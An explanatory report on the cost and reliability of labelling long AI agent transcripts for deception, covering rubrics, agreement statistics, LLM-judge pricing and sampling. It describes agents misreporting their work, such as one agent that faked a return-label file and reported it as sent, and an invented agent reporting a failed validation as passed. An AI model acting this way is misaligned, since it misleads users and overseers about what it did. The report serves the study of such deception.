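# Labelling Long Model Transcripts for Deception: Annotation Cost and Sampling Strategies

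## What is being labelled, and what do the labels mean?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly writing a message or calling a tool, such as a shell command or a web search, and reading what comes back. A transcript is the full ordered record of one run. Labelling a transcript for deception means reading it and marking where, if anywhere, the agent misled someone. Both human annotators and LLM judges do this work. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to assign the labels an annotator would assign. Researchers use the labels to compare models and to train automatic detectors. When something has gone wrong, investigators use them to work out what an agent did.

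A transcript usually contains the initial task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Some transcripts also include the model's reasoning, the text it writes before it acts. The institute, a UK government body, collected 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, from agents built on nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises. It most often reports pass rates, the share of attempts that solved the task, but it looked beyond them partly because agents with similar pass rates can differ in how often they misreport progress or omit important information. Coding agents can produce even longer transcripts. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a single session can reach millions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and well over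 a hundred turns.

This report will return to the following invented example. An agent works for 2,000 turns of about 500 tokens each, or about a million tokens in total. At turn 340, a tool result shows that a validation run, which tests the work on held-back data, has failed. At turn 1,710, the agent tells its user that validation passed. Neither turn looks deceptive alone, because failed runs are routine and an honest agent would also report a pass if validation had passed. The evidence of deception comes from comparing the two turns, which are about 685,000 tokens apart.

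### Turns, spans, pairs and whole transcripts

The smallest unit that gets a label here is a turn, meaning one message or one action with its result. Logging programs divide runs into steps differently. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents an annotation tool that reads six trace formats. One format separates agent invocations, chat and tool executions, another has only messages, and some nest steps inside other steps. The same run can therefore have a different number of steps depending on which program recorded it, and this changes any rate per step.

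An annotator can also label a span, a stretch of text that they mark out. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three language models labelled spans of ten transcripts by the kind of action the agent was taking. All three marked 523 spans in common and gave the same action and sub-action to 330 of them (63%). In a second set of ten transcripts, agreement fell as the categories became finer. These labels concern actions in general, but the same trade-off applies to deception labels, since a more specific label is more useful to later readers but harder for annotators to agree on.

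Labels on whole transcripts are the simplest to count but leave out the most detail. Huang and colleagues show a run in which a coordinating agent passed sub-questions to two workers and ended with the right answer. A run-level scheme would score it a success, even though its steps include eight wasted search cycles and a check in which the worker's own reasoning contradicted its reply. Labelling a 2,000-turn transcript "deceptive" doesn't show a second reader where the deception occurs.

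Labelling pairs of turns solves that problem. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of agents doing everyday tasks in simulated shopping, email and payment applications. It gives one verdict for the whole run but ties the explanation to a particular misleading event. For each event, the LLM judge must identify the turn of the misleading report and, where the label depends on it, the earlier turn at which the agent learned the fact in question. The pair for the invented transcript would be (340, 1,710), which a second reader could check in minutes. Finding the pair is harder, since 2,000 turns form almost two million possible pairs.

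How much a labeller reads is a separate choice from what the labeller marks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-DECEPTION*, simulated a consulting project of 14 linked tasks and had an LLM judge label each round of work with access to the full history. They compared this with a judge that saw only the step after each disruptive event. The full-history judge flagged a larger share of rounds for all four models, by 2.4 to 12.6 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 51.1% to 63.7%. The invented example would lead one to expect a gap in this direction, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the extra flags may not be correct and the two judges may not have covered the same rounds.

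### Deception and honest error

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that philosophers commonly define deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief, and lying as asserting to someone a falsehood that the speaker does not believe. Under these definitions, an error is not a lie, and misleading someone by accident is not deception. They are difficult to apply to language models because of the question of intention. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that calling a transcript strategically deceptive requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and that for current models the facts may not settle such claims. In one of their tests, they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept calling itself Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it.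 They conclude that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed, in which case the model was honestly mistaken.

Projects that need thousands of labels choose narrower targets. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) labels only knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. It does not label intent or statements that are true but misleading. It calls a falsehood contextual when the preceding text, such as a tool result, contains clear evidence against it, so an annotator can label it from the transcript alone. Other knowing falsehoods are introspective, such as a model's false denial that it has a hidden goal, which reads the same as a true denial. Zhang and colleagues label behaviour by asking whether a report materially misled the user, given what the agent had observed and done. They count concealment and evasive wording as well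 as plain falsehood.

Deception here means a statement or omission that misleads someone about what the model had reason to believe. Zhang and colleagues also include omissions. Annotators do not need to determine the model's motive, but they do need to determine what it had seen by that point in the transcript.

One of their cases illustrates the distinction. Two agents had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to the user's friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user this. The other created its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher task score.

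Most false statements in transcripts have explanations other than deception. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instructs its labellers not to count miscalculations, misread options, answers the model later revises, or deceptive plans it considers and drops, and its rubric treats a contradiction by itself as insufficient evidence. *AI Deception* (2025) considers a citation that a model invents because it has no access to the references to be an error, not a strategy. In one run described by Xu and colleagues, their judge passed a small arithmetic error as honest but flagged a figure that was inflated tenfold and supported with a false formula. A human expert agreed with both decisions.

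Some researchers avoid the question of what the speaker knew by labelling the effect on the listener. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) counted a transcript in one set of conversations as deceptive if a participant talking to a dishonest agent dropped a correct answer or lost more than 20 percent of their confidence in it. This is easy to measure, but the labels miss lies that the listener sees through. The rule also wouldn't work where nobody knows beforehand which agents are dishonest, because honest mistakes change people's minds too.

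The label also depends on when the agent learned something. Zhang and colleagues stipulate that the result of code run at turn *t* can establish what the agent knew only from turn *t* + 1 onward. Later evidence may show that a claim was false, but not that the agent knew this at the time. In the invented example, the agent has the failed result from turn 341 onward, well before its report, but that is not enough to show that the report is deceptive. The agent may have fixed a bug and successfully rerun validation at turn 900, in which case the report is true. Or it may have told the user about the failure at turn 400, and the later message may refer to a different test.

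Alternatively, the result may no longer have been in the text the model received. Long-running agents accumulate more text than their model can take in at once, so Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends compaction and clearing old tool results. In compaction, the agent summarises its history or keeps a selection of it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model then receives only the compacted version. *T1* (2026) reports a training campaign in which mismatched settings made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail, leaving the agents with only a short fragment of their history. The agents repeated work they had already finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

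A complete log may thus contain a tool result that the model could no longer see. If compaction removed the failed validation at turn 800 and the summary did not mention it, the agent had no evidence either way when it claimed at turn 1,710 that validation had passed. Rubrics could classify this claim differently. *Confidently Deceptive* would probably treat it as an unsupported inference, and therefore an error. Under the rule in Zhang and colleagues, it counts as falsification because it is an explicit claim that the execution record contradicts. To decide such cases consistently, a labeller needs the summaries as well as the log, or a belief record, which is a turn-by-turn table of what the model had seen, concluded and told others.

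Reasoning text helps labellers when it exists. Smith and colleagues accept that a model's plain statement of an intent to deceive generally settles the label. But a model can deceive without stating its intent, and a labeller who relies on such statements will mark all of those cases as honest. In *DECOR* (2026), two experts labelled the model's thoughts and its response separately for each of 600 short scenarios.

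### Measuring a labeller

Suppose, again as an invention, that a reader (a person or a model) labels 1,000 transcripts of which 20 are truly deceptive.

| | Truly deceptive | Truly honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of deceptive items, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of deceptive items the reader catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest items the reader wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

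The low precision is due more to the rarity of deception than to careless reading. If the same reader labelled 500 deceptive and 500 honest transcripts with the same recall and false positive rate, they would make 400 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 94%. Research collections can be balanced like this. Hollinsworth and colleagues train their detectors on data split evenly between the two labels. That is sensible for training, but precision measured on a balanced set does not indicate precision in a collection where one transcript in fifty is deceptive.

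Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers after removing the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If we treat the true labels in the table as a second labeller's, the two labellers agree on 16 + 931 transcripts, or 94.7%. If they flagged transcripts at the same rates but independently, they would agree on 91.8% by chance (0.065 × 0.02 for both flagging, plus 0.935 × 0.98 for neither flagging). Kappa divides the agreement above chance, 0.029, by the maximum possible, 0.082, which gives about 0.36. A labeller who never flagged anything would agree with the true labels 98% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

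Published figures need the same care. Huang and colleagues report that two models agreed on 91% of 22 answers, with a kappa of 0.82. That is far better than the 0.36 above, although the raw agreement is lower, because chance alone would have produced only about 50% agreement. Kappa also depends on the number of categories. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception in a multi-agent game, one annotator matched the automatic classifier on 96% of 24 runs under both a detailed scheme and a coarser one of honest, mixed and deceptive. Kappa was 0.95 under the detailed scheme but 0.91 under the coarse one, where chance matches are more common. Kappa measures only agreement, so two labellers who miss the same lies will still agree perfectly. This is one reason to test labellers on planted deceptions, whose correct labels the researchers know in advance.

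### Finding cases and estimating a rate

An investigator wants to find the specific transcripts and turns that contain deception. Someone comparing two models, or checking whether a change in training reduced deception, wants to know the rate at which it occurs. A method that works well for one of these aims can work badly for the other.

If annotators read the 65 flagged transcripts in the table without error, they find 16 of the 20 deceptive runs after reading 6.5% of the collection, which is an excellent result for an investigator. Dividing those 16 runs by the size of the collection gives a prevalence estimate of 1.6%, which is too low, and the annotators can't identify the four missed runs from the 65 transcripts. The raw share of flags, 6.5%, is more than three times the true rate of 2%. If the annotators instead read 65 transcripts drawn at random, the estimated rate would average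 2% over many draws. But a single draw contains 1.3 deceptive runs on average, and about one draw in four contains none.

The same benchmark can be used for both aims. MASK, a widely used honesty test, puts a model under pressure to contradict facts it has been given. Smith and colleagues observe that MASK was presented as a measure of a model's propensity to lie, but later work has used it to test deception detectors, which requires every individual label to be right. Labelling errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but not for a detector that learns from each example.

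Undecided cases also matter differently to an investigator than to someone estimating a rate. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 477 tasks. Their judge reached a decision on 405 runs and called 7 of them deceptive, a rate of 1.7%. An investigator can read the other 72 runs, but leaving them undecided makes the overall rate uncertain. Even if every decided label is correct, the rate over all 477 runs could be anywhere from 1.5% to 16.6%.

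A rate also depends on the unit being counted. The invented agent deceived its user in one of 2,000 turns, so the prevalence is 0.05% by turn but 100% by transcript, since there is only one transcript. Xu and colleagues found a rate of 21% per round for Claude Sonnet 4, and Zhang and colleagues found 13% per run for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the units differ, these figures do not show that the newer model deceives less.

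## What does it cost to read a transcript of thousands of turns?

In the invented transcript, which is about a million tokens long, two turns reveal the deception: 340 and 1,710. A reader who doesn't know where to look has to read most of the transcript. The cost depends on the transcript's length, how many people or model calls review it, and how much earlier text each decision requires.

### Human readers

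English prose averages about 0.75 words per token, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. At that speed, reading the invented transcript once takes 52.5 hours.

Let *T* be the number of turns, *L* the tokens per turn, *R* the number of readers, *A* the hours a third person spends settling their disagreements (adjudication), and *w* the hourly wage. At 238 words per minute a person reads 14,280 words an hour, so:

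cost = *w* × (*R* × 0.75 × *L* × *T* / 14,280 + *A*)

Two readers need 105 hours between them. If they disagree about 30 turns and the adjudicator spends ten minutes on each, that adds five hours. At $20 an hour, the labelling costs about $2,200. At $100 an hour, an assumed rate for a specialist, it costs about $11,000.

Published projects have paid close to the lower wage. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) paid people $20 an hour plus a bonus to label their own conversations with language models for *AttuneBench*. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) paid annotators with a background in software engineering $12.66 per agent transcript. Each transcript took 30 to 40 minutes, so the pay was $19 to $25 an hour. *TRACER* (2026) reports a rate of 50 yuan an hour, roughly $7, for ten annotators with about a year's experience of labelling AI data.

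The estimate of 52.5 hours could be too high or too low. Brysbaert's figure is for ordinary prose, whereas agent transcripts are full of code, file listings and error messages. Readers can skim repetitive tool output, but they may have to go back over earlier passages to check a later claim. The formula also leaves out the time spent recording labels, which at ten seconds per turn would add 5.6 hours for each reader.

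### LLM judges

The cost of an LLM judge is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price. Output tokens include any reasoning the judge writes before its answer. The number of input tokens depends on how researchers divide the transcript.

In the simplest design, the judge reads the whole transcript once, which takes *L* × *T* tokens, or one million here. A second design splits the transcript into overlapping windows. If each window has 50 turns and starts 40 turns after the previous one, the total is about *L* × *T* × 50/40 tokens, or 1.25 million, spread over 50 calls. In a third design, the judge gives a separate verdict on every turn and rereads all the earlier turns each time. The first call contains one turn and the last contains 2,000, so the total is *L* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2, or about one billion tokens.

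The windows cost little more than a single pass, but the judge can't detect the invented deception from them. No window contains two turns more than 49 apart, so the judge never sees turns 340 and 1,710 together. In the third design, the judge sees the failed validation when labelling turn 1,710. The design also hides all later turns, which helps the judge assess only what the agent could have known at the time.

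In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. The figures below cover the transcript but not instructions or output.

| Design | Calls | Input tokens | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 with caching | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1 | 1 million | $4 | no saving | does not fit |
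| Windows of 50 turns, advancing by 40 | 50 | 1.25 million | $5 | almost no saving | $12.50 |
| Every turn with all earlier turns | 2,000 | 1,000.5 million | $4,002 | $205 | last 156 turns do not fit |

The gaps in the last column are due to a limit on prompt length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. Opus 5.5 has a window of one million tokens, but even with that model a researcher would have to remove a few turns to make room for the instructions. The longest trace in Deshpande and colleagues was 7.5 million tokens, too long for either model to read in one pass.

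Long prompts can also cost more per token. OpenAI doubles Astra's input price for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. Reading the invented transcript in two halves would therefore cost $20, while reading it in four quarters would cost $10. The overlapping windows, at $12.50, are cheaper than the two halves even though they contain 25% more text.

### What prompt caching changes

With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed opening of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million each time a later call reuses it.

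Reusing stored text greatly reduces the cost when the judge labels every turn with all earlier turns in view, because each call repeats the previous prompt and adds one turn. Over the whole transcript, the calls reuse *L* × *T*(*T* − 1)/2 tokens, or 999.5 million, which costs $199.90. Storing the transcript's million tokens once costs another $5. The total with Opus 5.5 falls from $4,002 to about $205. Claude Fable 5.2 has twice the ordinary input price but the same price for reused text, so it would cost about $210. These totals assume that each call comes before the stored text expires. Storing the text for an hour instead of five minutes would add $3 with Opus 5.5.

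Caching doesn't help a judge that reads a transcript once and answers one question. If researchers ask ten separate questions about the same transcript, caching cuts the cost with Opus 5.5 from $40 to $6.80. It saves almost nothing on overlapping windows, because it works only when prompts share an opening, and the ten turns that neighbouring windows share are at the end of one prompt and the beginning of the next.

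For the same reason, a prompt should put the transcript first and the question last. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* put the grading criterion before the text to be graded, so requests about different criteria differed before the text began. For nearly all the requests sent to Luna, an OpenAI model, OpenAI charged for the text as new cache storage. That cost $0.25 per million tokens, more than the $0.20 for ordinary input without caching.

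Output can be a large part of the cost when the input is short or cached. In the same study, output made up 79% of the cost of a DeepSeek judge that graded one criterion at a time. If the judge of the invented transcript wrote 1,000 tokens about each turn, the output would add $40 to the $205. If it wrote 1,000 tokens about each window instead, the output would add $1 to the $5.

Anthropic halves the price for work that can wait, so a single pass with Opus 5.5 would cost $2. The company's smallest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. It could read all 50 windows for about 12 cents.

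For 1,000 transcripts of this length, two human readers and an adjudicator would cost about $2.2 million, and a single pass with Opus 5.5 would cost about $4,000. Even with caching, labelling every turn with all earlier turns in view would cost $205,000, which is too much for routine use.

### What projects have spent

Annotators in real projects work much faster than Brysbaert's 238 words per minute. Deshpande and colleagues published a set of 148 traces in May 2025, from agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. The raw research traces averaged 287,000 tokens, which would take about 15 hours to read at Brysbaert's speed, but annotators took about 30 minutes on each. The raw software traces averaged 617,000 tokens, or about 32 hours of reading, and annotators took about 40 minutes on each. They can't have read the raw files word for word. Much of the text was probably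 formatting and repeated context that they could skip.

These figures can't be scaled up to the invented transcript with any confidence. At the same number of tokens per hour, one annotator would finish it in one to two hours. But the 148 traces contained only 1,987 logged steps, about 13 each, so the annotators spent two to three minutes on each step. At that rate, 2,000 turns would take 74 to 99 hours. The true figure probably lies between these estimates, because the steps in those traces were much longer than 500 tokens. The annotators were also looking for many kinds of error, most of which require less comparison between distant passages than deception does.

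Deshpande and colleagues spent longer checking labels than assigning them. They ran four rounds of checks, each taking about 20 minutes per trace, which raised the total to between 110 and 120 minutes per trace. The checks changed the labels on between 5% and 6% of steps in the traces they reviewed.

Other projects report similar times for the labelling itself. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators spent 20 minutes on a customer-service transcript and 30 minutes on a data-analysis one, although an LLM judge had already marked the suspected errors. *MAADBench* (2026) cites an earlier project that spent 84.3 person-hours on 184 traces, or about 27 minutes each, and puts the cost at $9.20 per trace at a wage of $20 an hour.

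Review can take much longer than planned. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), professional annotators designed computer tasks, recorded themselves doing them, and then had the recordings reviewed. The vendor had estimated 1,960 hours for 850 recordings, but the work took 6,077.5 hours, or 7.15 hours per recording, because early calibration led to extra rounds of review. Review alone took 2,677.5 hours, more than the estimate for the whole project. The recordings averaged about 12 minutes, so reviewers spent roughly 16 minutes on each minute of recording.

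The adjudication time assumed above may also be too low. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators looked for the step at which a failed run first went wrong. Two people labelling the same run chose exactly the same step in 40.3% of cases, so a third person would have had to settle the rest.

The UK AI Security Institute had 6,390 transcripts, more than its staff could read. Most contained between 100 and 800 messages, and many had more than 10,000 words. Reading them all once would have taken about 4,500 hours if each had 10,000 words. The staff read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks, searched for fixed phrases such as refusals, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to scan 90 transcripts. The scanner checked each message for a particular statement, such as that the task was impossible. Checking for one statement across the 90 transcripts cost about £30, and the whole exercise cost about £300. At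 the same rate, scanning the full collection would have cost about £21,000. That is probably an overestimate, since the 90 were failed attempts that had used up their token budget.

The institute first gave the scanner whole transcripts, but got more reliable results by scanning one message at a time. That works for refusals, which are visible in a single message, but would not work for the invented deception, because the scanner saw neither the tool results nor the agent's earlier messages.

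A project can run out of budget even when a model does the annotation. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read failed runs in full and complete a 38-field record for each. They started with 203 traces and completed 96 records within their budget. The runs were short, with a median of 33 steps in one group and 9 in another. They dropped seven traces of more than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". That limit is about 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of the invented transcript, and current models accept far more. At Opus 5.5's prices, the input for a trace of that length costs 20 cents, so input was probably not the main expense.

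Such limits also affect which records a project ends up with. The smaller of the two collections that Wang and colleagues used lost six of its 19 traces to the length limit, which left mostly short ones. In the study by Lubrano and colleagues, participants decided when to end a conversation, knowing they would have to label every turn. For each turn they answered at least ten yes-or-no questions, wrote a response of their own and compared it with two others. The minimum length was five exchanges and the median was six. Lubrano and colleagues call turn-level annotation "labor-intensive" and say that participants often preferred shorter conversations. They expected each session to take 30 to 90 minutes, including the conversation, or about 5 to 15 minutes per turn. At that rate, labelling 2,000 turns in the same detail would take at least 167 hours.

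### Costs outside reading

Annotators need practice before their labels are usable. *LongRCA Bench* employed 22 computer science graduate students and used 100 trajectories to refine how they searched the history and recorded evidence. In *Counsel*, three annotators each labelled the same 15 trajectories before dividing up the rest.

Expert time is harder to reduce. *MAADBench* describes one project in which an expert wrote down the expected course of a task once and the researchers applied it to every run of that task, so 637 descriptions covered 5,169 traces. Deception labels can't be shared between runs because they depend on what each agent saw. An expert may also need to check information outside the transcript. Deshpande and colleagues did not do this, and note that it would have added to their times.

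Having a model draft the labels can shorten the search for evidence, but the people checking them still have to go through the whole transcript. *Failure as a Process* (2026) calls purely manual annotation of its 1,794 coding trajectories "prohibitively expensive", so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each one, with supporting evidence. Two people then reviewed each complete trajectory and settled every label.

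Some transcripts can go only to certain readers because they may contain personal data, security vulnerabilities or details of unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute withheld its agents' system prompt because publishing it might have compromised future tests. Lubrano and colleagues manually reviewed every conversation to remove identifying details. Restrictions can also raise the price of using LLM judges, since Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 10% more on recent models when a customer requires processing in a particular region.

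A change to the rubric can make finished labels out of date. Wang and colleagues tried their first rubric on 20 traces, found 14 points where its categories did not fit, then revised it and converted the 20 records to the new version. Their rubric requires each answer about a step to cite a specific step or line, so a later reader can check it without starting again. Without such references, a new definition of deception could mean another 105 hours of reading for the two people labelling the invented transcript. Rerunning a single-pass judge would cost another $4.

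## How reliably do people spot deception in long records?

Two people could spend 105 hours reading the invented transcript and both miss the deception. Psychologists have measured how well people detect lies and how well they find rare targets in images. This research is relevant to annotators, although none of it involved reading transcripts of thousands of turns.

### Judging human speakers

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which people judged whether others were lying or telling the truth. In all, 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements, each 52 seconds long and from a different speaker. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would usually have given 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of true statements. No group of judges averaged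 more than 73%.

Judges with this level of accuracy would be almost useless where deception is rare. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts were deceptive, they would flag about 9 of those and 382 of the honest ones. Only 2.4% of the flagged transcripts would be deceptive, barely more than the 2% expected from flagging at random.

But 54% is not an estimate of annotators' accuracy, because their task is different. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which judges had training or systematic aids, such as notes from repeated viewings of a video. The judges met a stranger briefly and had only the person's words and manner to go on. An annotator can reread a transcript, which often contains a tool result that contradicts the agent's claim. Recognising the conflict between turns 340 and 1,710 doesn't require skill at detecting lies.

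The figure is a better guide to introspective falsehoods, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, where the annotator can judge only the wording. The lack of a face or voice may matter little, since people in the experiments separated lies from truths about as well from written transcripts as from recordings with sound, and better than from silent video. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) describes one proposed explanation for poor lie detection, that people have false stereotypes of how liars behave. Annotators could have equally false ideas about how a deceptive model writes.

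Groups of judges that caught more lies also tended to doubt more true statements. Bond and DePaulo conclude that studies differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were, not in how well they could tell lies from truths. Instructions that make annotators more suspicious may therefore produce more flags without making them better at detecting deception. Bond and DePaulo also argue that people accept most statements at face value. An annotator who accepts the claim at turn 1,710 has no reason to go back and look for turn 340.

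### Missing rare targets

In most of these experiments, half of the statements were lies. The 1.7% rate for GPT-6 Astra suggests that deception by agents can be much rarer. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this effect in the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did.

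In an example based on Wolfe's experiments, reported by the Boston radio station WBUR (2011), a typical observer misses about four of 20 X-rayed weapons when they are mixed with 20 harmless bags, but eight or nine when the same weapons are in a pile of 1,000 bags. Recall falls from about 80% to 55–60%. An annotator who catches 80% of deceptive transcripts in a balanced test could therefore do considerably worse on a real collection where deception is rare.

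Later studies also found high miss rates. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches by people playing a luggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

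These frequencies are for particular types of item, so an annotator who often sees deception may still overlook a form that rarely occurs, such as a fabricated file. The miss rate also depends on how the target is defined. *How did I miss that?* compared searches for specific targets with searches for anything in a category. When the categorical targets were the rarer kind, observers missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific ones. "Deception" is a broad category, so a rubric that names particular forms, such as reporting a failed test as passed, might reduce misses.

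Chen and Howe explain the effect partly by people requiring more evidence before they report a target as targets become rarer. People therefore miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Some studies also find that people become worse at telling targets from other items. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and making people search for longer does not help when the search is difficult.

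Observers have missed fewer rare targets when researchers interrupted the search with short runs of images in which targets were common, and told observers whether they were right. In one experiment, observers searched 1,000 images, 2% of which contained targets. When researchers inserted ten 40-image blocks in which half the images contained targets, observers missed rare targets no more often than common ones. They also raised more false alarms, and the benefit of such a block wears off within a few dozen images. An investigator might accept more false alarms, since a second reader can dismiss them, but they would inflate an estimate of how often deception occurs.

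These experiments used images, so the size of the effect in transcripts is uncertain. It is also unclear which frequency determines what a reader expects. Only one turn in 2,000 is deceptive in the invented transcript, but an annotator hired to investigate a suspicious run may expect to find deception.

### Long sessions

Vigilance experiments, in which people watch for occasional signals, also suggest that people find rare items less often. However, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals are brief, while a medical scan stays in view until the reader moves on. A transcript also stays in view, so an annotator can recover from a lapse of attention by rereading. Misses also have causes other than tiredness. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, observers missed more of whichever target type was rarer even when the overall target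 rate stayed the same, which a general loss of vigilance would not explain.

None of these experiments resembles a reading task of 52.5 hours. At that pace, an annotator would reach turn 340 of the invented transcript after about nine hours and turn 1,710 about 36 hours later, which is more than five working days at seven hours a day. Even a tireless annotator would have to remember a routine failed run from the previous week or have made a note of it. Annotators who skim, as Deshpande and colleagues' annotators must have done, may never have read the first turn closely.

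### How well annotators agree in recent studies

The two experts who labelled 600 scenarios for *DECOR* reached a kappa of 0.870 for the model's thoughts and 0.836 for its responses. For responses to education scenarios, kappa was only 0.554, because the experts found it hard to tell evasive wording from the simplification that teaching requires. They disagreed on more than a fifth of these responses. The low kappa was not due to deception being rare, since 42.5% of the responses were deceptive.

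In *Four Bridges*, three people labelled 24 runs of a game in which one of four agents secretly knows which of four rooms is dangerous. Their agreement on eight categories of behaviour was 0.71 by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows any number of annotators. By convention, values between 0.667 and 0.800 support only tentative conclusions, and this figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 runs.

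Two rules in the rubric accounted for most of the disagreement between the annotators and the study's automatic classifier. The first depends on who first proposed sending another agent to the dangerous room. An agent that knows about the danger and proposes this has "lured" the other agent, while one that only endorses someone else's plan without a warning has "withheld" information. Under the second rule, a run in which an agent deceives and then discloses the danger is "mixed", because the deception still counts.

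Both studies used very short records. One published example from *DECOR* has about 200 words, including the prompt, compared with 750,000 in the invented transcript. The runs in *Four Bridges* average about 25 messages, and the game delivers at most 256 characters of each. Deception was also common, occurring in 47% of the responses in *DECOR* and 73% of the runs in *Four Bridges*.

The disagreements explained in these two studies were about how to classify behaviour that the annotators could easily see. In a long transcript, annotators may also disagree because one of them missed the relevant turn. That may have happened in *LongRCA Bench*, where two people usually chose different steps.

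### Agreement when flags are rare

Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 turns. Each flags 20 as deceptive, and they have 10 flags in common.

| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First annotator does not flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two annotators agree on 980 of the 1,000 turns, or 98%. If they had flagged turns independently at the same rates, they would have agreed on 96.08% by chance (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98). Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. Raw agreement is high because neither annotator flagged 970 of the turns. Each annotator flagged only 10 of the 20 turns that the other flagged.

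When both annotators flag the same share of turns, *p*, and *s* is the share of each one's flags that the other also made, the formula simplifies to:

κ = (*s* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

When flags are rare, *p* is close to zero, so kappa is close to the overlap, *s*, which is 0.5 here. If each annotator had flagged 500 turns and they had still agreed on 98% of turns, they would have shared 490 flags, and kappa would have been 0.96.

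Kappa also depends on very few turns when flags are rare. It would rise to 0.74 with 15 shared flags instead of 10, and fall to 0.23 with 5. Publishing the whole table lets readers see how few turns are involved.

The table also doesn't show how many deceptive turns exist. Suppose all 30 flagged turns are deceptive. Each annotator caught half of the other's cases, so if their misses are unrelated, each has an estimated recall of 50%. The true total would then be about 40 (20 × 20 / 10), including about ten that neither annotator flagged. But there could be another 40 deceptive turns of a kind that neither annotator recognises. The table would be the same, but each annotator's recall would be 25%.

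### Double reading and adjudication

In double reading, two people label everything independently, and a third often settles their disagreements. Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, reads mammograms this way, according to Chen and Howe.

The benefit depends on whether the two readers miss the same deceptive transcripts. The figures below use the earlier collection of 1,000 transcripts, 20 of them deceptive, and assume that each reader has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. They also assume that the readers' false alarms are unrelated and that the adjudicator is always right.

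| | One reader | Two readers and adjudicator, unrelated misses | Two readers and adjudicator, identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts caught | 16 | about 19 | 16 |
| Honest transcripts wrongly flagged | 49 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Transcripts sent to the adjudicator | none | about 100 | about 93 |

In both cases adjudication removes nearly all the false flags and raises precision from 25% to more than 85%. It recovers a transcript that one reader missed only if the other flagged it, because the adjudicator doesn't see transcripts that both readers passed as honest.

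Chen and Howe cite earlier image search experiments in which two observers tended to miss the same targets, which makes double reading a poor remedy for the low-prevalence effect. Two annotators with the same training could likewise both skip the same long tool output. It might help to have one read forward and note failures while the other starts from the agent's claims and looks back for the evidence behind each one.

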